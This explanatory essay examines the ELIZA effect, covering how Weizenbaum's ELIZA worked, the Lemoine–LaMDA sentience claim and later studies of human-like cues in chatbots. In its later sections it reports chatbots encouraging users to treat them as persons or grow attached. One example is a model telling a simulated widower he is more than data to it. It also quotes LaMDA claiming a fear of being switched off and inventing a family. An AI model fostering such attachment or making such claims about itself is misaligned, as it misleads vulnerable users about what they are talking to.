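# The ELIZA effect: how human-like dialogue systems win trust

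## What did Weizenbaum see in people's reactions to ELIZA?

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a computer program because of how it converses. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s. People typed sentences on an electric typewriter and ELIZA typed replies, often by turning their own words back into questions. Some people confided in it, and Weizenbaum spent much of his later career arguing about what that meant. The argument resumed in 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's LaMDA program was sentient.

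ELIZA was an early dialogue system, a program that people converse with in text or speech. Today's chatbots are also dialogue systems. The ELIZA effect is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human.

The claim that a program seems like a person is different from the claim that people trust it too much, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chat assistant named Anna that writes "I" and tells a customer it is sorry to hear about her headache. The name, the "I" and the sympathy are human-like cues, meaning features of a system's output, appearance or description that encourage people to treat it as a person. If the customer judges that Anna has mental states, that judgment is called mind attribution. She may attribute intelligence (reasoning, memory, planning) to Anna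 without attributing experience (emotions, sensations), or the reverse.

Suppose a customer asks Anna, an automated assistant, whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Her trust is her attitude that Anna will give a good answer, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Her reliance is what she does with the answer, such as taking the pill. Neither is a mistake in itself. If Anna answers 99 in 100 such questions correctly, the customer is right to trust it highly, whatever she believes about its feelings. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants, such as expecting 99 right answers in 100 when Anna would give 80. Over-reliance is acting on the system's output when it is wrong. People can also overtrust a dosage calculator that has no name or other human-like cues, so overtrust alone does not show that human-likeness caused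 the harm. Showing that would require comparing Anna with an equally reliable assistant that lacks those cues.

### How the program worked

In *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced the program, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to dispel the illusion by explaining how the program worked. Once someone explains a program plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away".

ELIZA scans the user's line from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. As it scans, the program also swaps pronouns, so that "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it drops everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. It therefore works on only a single phrase or sentence from each input.

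ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. The sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" and "everybody". Without ranks, ELIZA would use the first and might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind, so ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

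Each keyword has a list of templates, called decomposition rules, which ELIZA tries in order until one fits. Each template has its own reassembly rules for building a reply. Weizenbaum's worked example was the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The template splits the sentence into four parts: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then puts the third part in the slot marked 3, producing "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA drops the opening words and copies "hate" into the reply without using any information about hatred, and it would copy "admire" the same way. A stricter template, (0 YOU 1 ME), matches only if there is exactly one word between the pronouns, so it would fit this sentence but not "It seems you hate and love me".

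The working version differs slightly from the textbook one. Because the scan has already swapped the pronouns, the stored template reads (0 I 0 YOU). This template has seven replies, and ELIZA uses all seven before repeating any. The first time a user made such a remark, ELIZA would answer "Why do you think I hate you", and the reply from the worked example would come third.

When the input contains no keyword, ELIZA either outputs an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on" or reuses something the speaker said earlier. For this second option, the program stores a reworked copy of any sentence in which "my" is the highest-ranking keyword. In the paper's sample conversation, the speaker mentions early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Many exchanges later, the speaker types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword. ELIZA then retrieves the oldest stored sentence and outputs a question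 about whether that has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". The question reads as if a therapist had connected the two remarks.

People who remember "ELIZA" do not all remember the same program. Weizenbaum never published the source code, and for decades people knew the program from his description and from imitations. *ELIZA Reanimated*, a 2025 paper by Jeff Shrager and colleagues, reports that Shrager found the original in Weizenbaum's archives and that the team got it running on an emulator. In *The Limits of Computation*, David Berry, who belongs to the same project, counts at least five major versions. Unlike the version described in the 1966 paper, the recovered one, from 1965, cuts sentences at the word "but", and it lacks one function that the paper describes. Berry also reports that Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in LISP without having seen Weizenbaum's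 code, and that Shrager's own short version in BASIC appeared in a magazine in 1977 and ran on home computers.

Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into how people and machines converse, and did not mean to invent the chatbot. ELIZA's rules were in a separate file, called the script, which anyone could replace. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German. The one that became famous was DOCTOR.

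### Why a therapist

DOCTOR imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist is one of the few people who can pose as knowing almost nothing of the world and still seem to be doing the job well, so the program could discuss a subject without knowing about it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

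Speakers assume that their partner has a purpose, and Weizenbaum thought this assumption was central. It lets them keep feeling heard and understood, and they defend that feeling by crediting the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. All of this comes from the speaker. Weizenbaum added that people do the same with each other, and that the impression may be just as illusory then. But if the replies become too hard to explain away, the speaker's whole image of the partner can collapse.

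The script's rule about "everybody" rests on a real hypothesis about how people talk, and Weizenbaum did not claim that the script was empty. But he judged understanding by the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one has heard, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input. He conceded that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought a useful successor would have to reveal where its knowledge ended.

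In the paper's most cited observation, Weizenbaum reported in the closing discussion that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, after the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether they can pass for people in typed conversation. To make the test rigorous, he suggested telling subjects that a person in another room was typing, then degrading the program step by step to find the point at which they stopped believing this. He also wanted to know what part the opening instructions played. He did not report such an experiment in the paper, nor did he give the number of subjects or what they had been told.

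Weizenbaum also applied this idea to decision-making. Important decisions increasingly depended on computer output, he wrote, and the people responsible for them had to judge how credible that output was, much as ELIZA's users did. ELIZA showed how easily a program can create the illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there." He only suggested that people might overtrust a program because it seems human, and the paper doesn't test this.

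### What people did

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described the reactions to ELIZA that had alarmed him. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a short summary of the book, lists three: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language.

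IEEE Spectrum retells the famous anecdote about Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program over many months and still insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum wrote that he was startled by how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He had not realized that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* dates this last remark to 1967, but it comes from his 1976 book.

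The secretary's request for privacy is not strong evidence that she thought the program understood her. Weizenbaum had already told the story in a 1967 article, as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was treating it as a symptom of a problem. A more ordinary explanation for the request is that few people want their employer reading over their shoulder. DOCTOR typed onto paper, and the scholar Nick Montfort, whom Berry quotes, compares the printed record of a session to a diary, which people want to keep private even though they don't think it understands them.

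Pamela McCorduck, a writer who worked at Stanford in 1965, witnessed a second case there when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov tried a program that was also called Doctor. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program answered "Tell me about your family", and Yershov confided his worries about his wife and children while several people looked on. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) says this moment made artificial intelligence matter to her. Yershov knew he was typing to a machine. McCorduck writes that he was "playing (or not)" with the demonstration, and the evidence doesn't really settle which.

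Weizenbaum's users could plausibly have been playing along too. He reported that ELIZA performed best when users had first been instructed to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Somebody who follows that instruction will say intimate things, and an observer cannot tell whether this person attributes a mind to the program, is cooperating with a game, or finds it useful to put troubles into words. Distinguishing these explanations would require at least a group with different instructions and a question afterwards about what people believed.

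The psychiatrists' reactions are a different kind of evidence, because they were judging what the program could do. According to the book's introduction, transcribed in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), a number of them seriously believed that DOCTOR could grow into a nearly completely automatic form of psychotherapy. The best known was Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist behind the Stanford program, who worked with Weizenbaum for a time before they fell out over who deserved credit. According to McCorduck, Colby argued that patients in state psychiatric hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month, if they were lucky, and that a program they could use at any time seemed better than that. McCorduck took Colby's side and made an enemy of Weizenbaum, so she is not a neutral source. Still, a person could accept Colby's argument while believing that the program understood nothing.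 Whether accepting it means trusting the program too much depends on whether the program would help patients, and nobody in these accounts had measured that.

The belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding comes closest to plain overestimation, since the 1966 paper had already explained why it was false. But this too is Weizenbaum's account of what others believed.

DOCTOR also gave almost no advice. It asked questions and repeated users' phrases, so the anecdotes cannot show that people relied on bad answers. They are decent evidence that some people treated a very simple program as a conversational partner, sometimes knowing exactly what it was.

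### The argument of the 1976 book

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) condensed Weizenbaum's main argument into three steps. First, it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into a language. Third, it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

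Weizenbaum meant the second step to apply however capable computers become. He wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on" the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But it would have acquired that intelligence through a different life from a human one, so he thought it would always remain alien in some human affairs. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. He still argued that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A far better program than ELIZA would remove the worry about overtrust, since people would then be right to expect good answers, but the moral objection would remain.

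John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976. Much of the quarrel was personal. According to Weizenbaum's reply, McCarthy attributed the book to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind it. His substantive argument was that if computers should not do a task, nobody should, and he saw no good objection to letting a machine treat patients if it could cure them. In a Physics Today review (1977), he acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit on what computers could solve, except where the task required understanding humans. He wrote that Weizenbaum's point was moral and that his arguments used "the 1960's technology of moralistic invective". He objected most to the idea that scientists may not even try out certain hypotheses because they are "obscene".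 One reader complained in a letter, *Book-review complaint* (1977), that the magazine should not have given the book to McCarthy.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered McCarthy's question about cures by noting that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, yet one still asks what harm it does. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do the culture too much harm. This does answer McCarthy, but it includes a prediction about patients that Weizenbaum offered as a belief. McCarthy's question therefore remains a challenge to anyone who cannot show the harm, but it does not affect what Weizenbaum had noticed about people at the typewriter.

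Buchanan also disliked the book's tone, but his disagreement was more practical. He argued that "whole person" is too vague to apply, and that we sometimes want institutions to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. He saw the danger in managers who do not understand the basis for a program's decisions or will not override them. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This is a proposal for reducing overtrust, but it does not answer Weizenbaum's objection that some tasks should stay with people even when a program deserves trust.

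### Where the phrase comes from

It is unclear who first used the term "ELIZA effect". IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum, but the phrase does not appear in the 1966 paper or the quoted passages of the book. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers string together. He did not coin the term, which was appearing in online forums by 1991. In extracts reproduced in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017), he writes that the illusion is "generally known as" the Eliza effect. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives the term a slightly different sense in its entry *ELIZA effect*, where it means people's tendency to attach associations from past experience to a term, as when a programmer sees "+"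 and expects addition.

Hofstadter gave the small example of a customer who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it prints "THANK YOU", but he was mainly criticizing his colleagues. When researchers write that a program "makes an analogy between heat flow and water flow", readers assume that it has some idea of heat and water, although the program he discussed had only a short list of empty tokens. A description in human terms is enough to create this impression, even without a conversation. He thought that even sophisticated writers on artificial intelligence made the mistake all the time.

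## Was Blake Lemoine's belief about LaMDA the ELIZA effect again?

Hofstadter complained that experts fall for the illusion too, and the best-known case since ELIZA involves an expert. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had spent seven years at Google, told the company that LaMDA, a dialogue system he had been testing, was sentient, meaning it could feel. Google rejected the claim and later fired him.

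### How Google built LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) learned to reply by training on text, whereas ELIZA followed rules that Weizenbaum had written. Google trained a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). The largest version had 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, given the conversation so far.

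Google then tuned the model on the judgments of paid raters, who marked whether replies were sensible, specific or interesting. A sensible reply made sense in context and contradicted nothing earlier in the conversation. A specific one could not have been given to just anybody, and an interesting one was likely to catch someone's attention. LaMDA generated several candidate replies, filtered out those it scored as unsafe and output the one with the best overall score. Sensibleness counted three times as much in that score as specificity or interest did.

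Raters also checked factual claims against outside sources, but they skipped claims the model made as an improvised persona, such as the paper's example, "I baked three cakes last week". This check would not have caught LaMDA inventing a lunch or a childhood.

LaMDA took on roles easily. To make it talk as Mount Everest, Thoppilan and colleagues opened the conversation with a single greeting in the mountain's voice, and raters judged 91% of the replies consistent with the role. Sometimes it wrote about the mountain in the third person instead. The researchers suspected it was reverting to its training text, in which most speakers are people. They also warned that users extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems are not human.

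### From a testing job to a dismissal

Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021, Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post story that made the case public, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. He had signed up to test whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech. During conversations about religion, he noticed it talking about its own rights and personhood and decided to press further.

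In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but nobody answered.

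The Post published its story on 11 June, and Lemoine put an edited transcript online. Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the matter and found "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". He did not list that evidence in the published statement, but he offered the general explanation that these systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences.

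Google fired Lemoine in July. In a statement reported by CNN (2022), the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" but said it had fired him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies.

Lemoine denied having hired an attorney for LaMDA. According to Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, he said that LaMDA had asked him to find one, that he invited an attorney to his house, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" after a conversation. Lemoine described himself as just the catalyst. He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the attorney began making filings, which Google denied.

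Finding the attorney was reliance. Whether it was over-reliance depends on whether LaMDA wanted a lawyer, or wanted anything.

### The transcript as evidence

In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one "interview". They edited some of their own prompts for readability but none of LaMDA's replies. Although they marked the edited prompts, readers often cannot see the exact words LaMDA was replying to, or know what the pair left out.

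In one of the edited prompts, near the start, Lemoine asked a leading question. He wrote that he assumed "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asked whether that was true. LaMDA replied "Absolutely" and added that it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person.

A model trained on human writing would be expected to continue this way. When someone in an interview or a story addresses a character as a conscious being, the character usually speaks as one. Agreement also fits the premise of the question, so it would probably count as sensible. Once LaMDA had claimed to be a person, a later denial would contradict that claim, and Google had tuned LaMDA to avoid contradictions. LaMDA could give such answers without having feelings, just as it could introduce itself as a mountain without being one.

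In the transcript's most quoted passage, Lemoine was the first to mention death. He asked what LaMDA was afraid of, and the reply described a deep fear of being turned off. He then asked whether that would be "something like death", and LaMDA replied that it would be exactly like death. CNN printed the two replies as one answer, without the question between them, so LaMDA appears to have brought up death unprompted.

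Tiku's own conversation with LaMDA served as a rough control. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted it to be a robot. This is a reasonable account of her result, but it applies equally well to his own conversations. *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022) quotes him as saying that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted. If LaMDA fitted its replies to the way people addressed it, it may have been consistent only because his questions were.

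Some of LaMDA's replies were also plainly untrue. It listed time with "friends and family" among its pleasures and said it sat quietly every day to meditate. When Lemoine asked why it told stories about things it had not done, such as being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathize. Its claims about fear and loneliness came from the same process as the claim about family, so they need support from outside the conversation.

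### Is "mistake" the right word?

Critics drew a stronger conclusion. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called the idea that LaMDA was sentient "nonsense on stilts". Marcus argued that LaMDA only predicts patterns in language, so nobody should be surprised that it imitates human dialogue convincingly, and that its output "doesn't actually mean anything at all". The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that we have machines that generate words mindlessly but "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them".

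Because LaMDA was trained on human talk, it would have produced much the same sentences about itself whether or not it felt anything. That is a good reason to disregard what it said about itself, but it does not prove that LaMDA felt nothing. That conclusion also depends on what experience requires, which is not settled. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, note that experts disagree about how to define subjective experience, how to detect it, and whether AI systems will ever have it. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, 82% were against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, but on future systems 39% were in favor and 27% against.

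Some philosophers would also give more weight to how people naturally talk about these systems. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument that if we can successfully predict a chatbot's output by treating it as an assistant with beliefs and goals, we have some reason to think it has them. The obvious reply is that the model is only playing a role. Even if the argument works, it supports beliefs and goals, but Lemoine's claim was about feelings.

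It is fair to call Lemoine's inference a mistake, whatever the truth about LaMDA, because he relied on conversation, which LaMDA's training had made nearly worthless as evidence of personhood. He told Tiku that he decides what is a person by talking to it, that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, and that he tried to prove it by experiment afterwards.

### How far the comparison with ELIZA goes

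Lemoine's own account of his method clearly fits the ELIZA effect. The conditions also favored it, with fluent first-person talk, leading questions and, according to CNN, thousands of messages. But the case differs from Weizenbaum's anecdotes in important ways.

Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a neural network with billions of weights, and he told it so. In the transcript he also wonders whether he is "just projecting or anthropomorphizing". Weizenbaum had expected a program to lose its magic once somebody explained it. But his explanation of ELIZA accounts for every reply the program gives, while knowing how Google trained LaMDA does not explain why it produced a particular sentence. Lemoine relied on this gap when he told LaMDA that some of its weights might correspond to feelings, but that nobody knew how to find them.

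According to Kahn, many AI ethicists concluded from Lemoine's case that companies should always make clear to people that they are talking to software. The case also shows the limits of that remedy, because Lemoine always knew LaMDA was software. He believed it was a person but not a human.

LaMDA was also far more capable than ELIZA. It could interpret a Zen koan and compose a fable on request, so crediting it with some intelligence was much less of an error than crediting ELIZA with any. LaMDA's output included the claim that it was lonely, so Lemoine only had to believe it, while people who confided in ELIZA had to read understanding into its replies.

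Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, not that it was reliable, so his case falls mostly outside the question of overtrust. After his dismissal he publicly accused LaMDA of bias. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports his complaint that it had described Muslims as more violent than Christians. But he had also told Tiku that it was the best research assistant he had ever had, with good ideas about famous unsolved problems. When she asked it for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested public transportation, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. Lemoine seems to have overrated LaMDA on some subjects even though he distrusted it on others, and he trusted it most when it wrote about itself.

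Agüera y Arcas had helped to dismiss Lemoine's claims, yet that same June he wrote in the Economist that in his conversations with LaMDA he "felt the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent. Both men had a strong impression of a mind, but only Lemoine concluded from it that LaMDA was a person with a right to a lawyer.

### How unusual was he?

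Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. About two-thirds attributed at least some subjective experience to it. In a later survey in Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% rated it at least minimally conscious. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more skeptical.

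The 74% can include people who think ChatGPT is very probably not conscious but will not rule it out, so it doesn't show that most people agree with Lemoine. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues instead asked a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, so a minority in each group must have given the idea a substantial chance. Lemoine was unusual in being nearly certain, but a milder form of his belief was not rare, even among AI researchers.

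Lemoine may have been more willing than most people to believe what a program said about itself. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants played a game against an AI and could earn more money by "harming" it. When they did, the AI vividly described its suffering and pleaded with them to stop. These claims had only a limited effect on whether participants believed the AI was sentient, and participants tended to think it was pretending.

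Those participants met the AI in only one game, whereas Lemoine had talked to LaMDA for months. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more also attributed more consciousness to it. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether long use produces the belief or people who already sense a mind in the program return to it more often.

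## Which design choices make a dialogue system seem human?

LaMDA and ELIZA worked in completely different ways, yet both left some people feeling that they were talking to someone, so part of the explanation must lie with people. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that affect how likely people are to anthropomorphize. The first is how readily knowledge of humans comes to mind. People know what it is like to be a person, so they start by assuming that something unfamiliar is like them, and correct that assumption as they learn more. This may be why children anthropomorphize most. The second is the wish to predict what things will do, since a program feels more predictable to people who assume it has intentions. The third is the wish for company, which may make lonely people more likely to see a machine as a person.

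*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this theory and adds that people mostly respond to cues automatically, without deciding that a computer has human characteristics. Lemoine, who argued for his belief at length, is an exception. But because the theory is about people, it cannot explain why one program seems more human than another.

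### Four groups of cues

*Mirages* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Abercrombie and colleagues draw on linguistics, psychology and computing to argue that developers should not add human-like features gratuitously. They treat human-likeness as a matter of degree. Any program that holds a conversation and does a job people used to do is already somewhat human-like, and each further cue makes it more so. They sort the cues in language into voice, content, register and style, and roles.

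Listeners infer a speaker's age, height and personality from voice alone. Hesitations strengthen the impression of a human speaker. Google's Duplex, which made telephone calls, included hesitations in its speech, and people took it for a human caller.

Content includes what a system claims about itself, such as having opinions or a family. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, about a quarter of dialogue systems' responses claimed abilities or activities unique to living things, such as eating or crying.

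Register and style can make a dialogue system seem human, through both pleasantries that carry no information and expressions of doubt. A developer may try to prevent overtrust by having the system write "I'm not sure, but" to warn users that it may be wrong. This phrase also makes the system sound more like a person.

Roles are the jobs that designers and users give a system. Most assistants act as secretaries, but some have in effect acted as doctors by offering diagnoses and treatment plans when users asked medical questions.

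A system can deny being human and still give off these cues. In the paper's main example, a user asks a language model whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The model replies that it has no physical form, sensations or emotions. But the reply uses "I" three times, and it says "I understand that many people enjoy" the sun, as though the model had thought about those people. The researchers' rewritten version removes every "I". It says that "generative language models" have no physical form and that "the data used to develop this model suggests" many people enjoy the sun. This version is stiffer, and it makes a claim about the training data that the model has no obvious way to check. The researchers offered it as an illustration and did not test whether readers found it less human.

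They recommend that developers expect people to personify their systems and decide case by case which cues suit the purpose. They worry less about people shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about people personifying a system that a company markets as empathetic or all-knowing. They recommend voices that listeners can recognize as artificial, and they ask researchers to reconsider whether sounding human is a sensible goal. They also want people in the field to stop describing systems in human terms, because they think such descriptions can influence the public more than a system's output does. They concede that some anthropomorphism may be inevitable in systems that use language, and that people may personify a system even if its designers try to remove every cue.

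### How often systems produce the cues

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tests for 14 human-like behaviours. Four are claims to personhood, including a personal history and the use of "I". Three are internal states (desires, emotions and agency), and three concern having a body. The other four build a relationship with the user: empathy, relatability, explicit talk of friendship or romance, and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate).

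A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user. It opened each conversation with a remark designed to draw out one of these behaviours, such as asking what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child, and fitted the remark to a scenario such as planning a trip or coping with burnout. Each conversation ran for five exchanges, and the researchers collected 960 with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three language models then judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, and the researchers used the majority judgement. They simply counted first-person pronouns.

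All four models behaved similarly. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. Relationship-building was the most common category overall, and human-like cues were most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train their models to be friendly but to avoid talking about childhood and family.

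The cues also built up over a conversation. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test of single replies would have missed them. A reply with a human-like cue was more likely than other replies to be followed by another such reply. The researchers wrote the opening remarks to provoke such behaviour, so the frequencies do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

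To check that these behaviours affect real people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show the behaviours often and the other rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4.0 and the second 3.25. Together, the behaviours made the system seem more human, but the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference, because the two versions differed in many ways at once. Even the second version scored slightly above the middle of the scale, which fits the concession in *Mirages* that designers cannot remove the impression entirely.

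*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a test of newer models, found large differences between companies, though it measured something else. It covered eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. In conversations of up to 12 exchanges, a language model played four users who gradually came to treat the chatbot as a person, grow attached to it or depend on it. One score measured how far a model accepted being treated as a person, from 0 (it kept a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (it actively encouraged the user).

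| Model | Developer | Average acceptance of being treated as a person (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0.70 |
| Grok, older fast version | xAI | 0.83 |

These averages include ordinary conversations in which the simulated user did not escalate, so some individual replies were more striking than the averages suggest. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, told a simulated widower named Ray, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray". Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, so Singh and colleagues attribute the differences to how companies train their models rather than to size.

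Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge and also played the users. It gave the lowest scores to other Claude models, which could reflect bias, but a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order on the overall score, which also covers attachment and dependency. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude as judge and 2.4 times the lowest with GPT-5.2, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

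### What users notice and what they have heard

Researchers chose the cues in these tests, but in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked users what they had noticed. In the first of two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike and 75% rated it conscious.

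Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot feel human or not. 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The researchers conclude that people respond to how a chatbot converses, not to an illusion of sentience.

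The figures fit that conclusion, but the two questions measured different things. People asked for reasons will name something observable, like a quick reply, from which they might infer consciousness. The 75% also calls for the same caution as the 74% in the Polish survey, since ticking "conscious" on a five-point scale after a pleasant chat takes little conviction.

The percentages for flow and speed count complaints as well as praise, so the 22.5% includes people who could tell from the timing that they were talking to a machine. But timing clearly matters to users, and a developer can change it without changing any of the system's statements about itself. Abercrombie and colleagues mention ChatGPT's animated dots and word-by-word replies, which can make the program seem to be thinking.

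The same chatbot also seemed more human in some countries than in others. On the five-point scale, its rating averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

People also have ideas about what a system is before they use it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a description alone can change those ideas. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated,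 on a seven-point scale, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

People who watched the companion video gave cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, an average rating of 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups. The averages were 2.15 and 1.62 for capacities the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions and being self-aware. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, did not change. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had not simply repeated what they had heard. The effect appeared again nine months later in a follow-up with 604 people.

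The effect is real but modest, since even the companion group rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The machine video did not reliably lower ratings compared with no video. A few minutes of explanation did not have the effect Weizenbaum had hoped for.

### Why developers keep the cues

Companies have a commercial reason to make systems human-like. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research in which human-like cues increased engagement and satisfaction, which helps a product spread. Many users also want more human-like systems. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an AI system more humanlike than the one they had just used.

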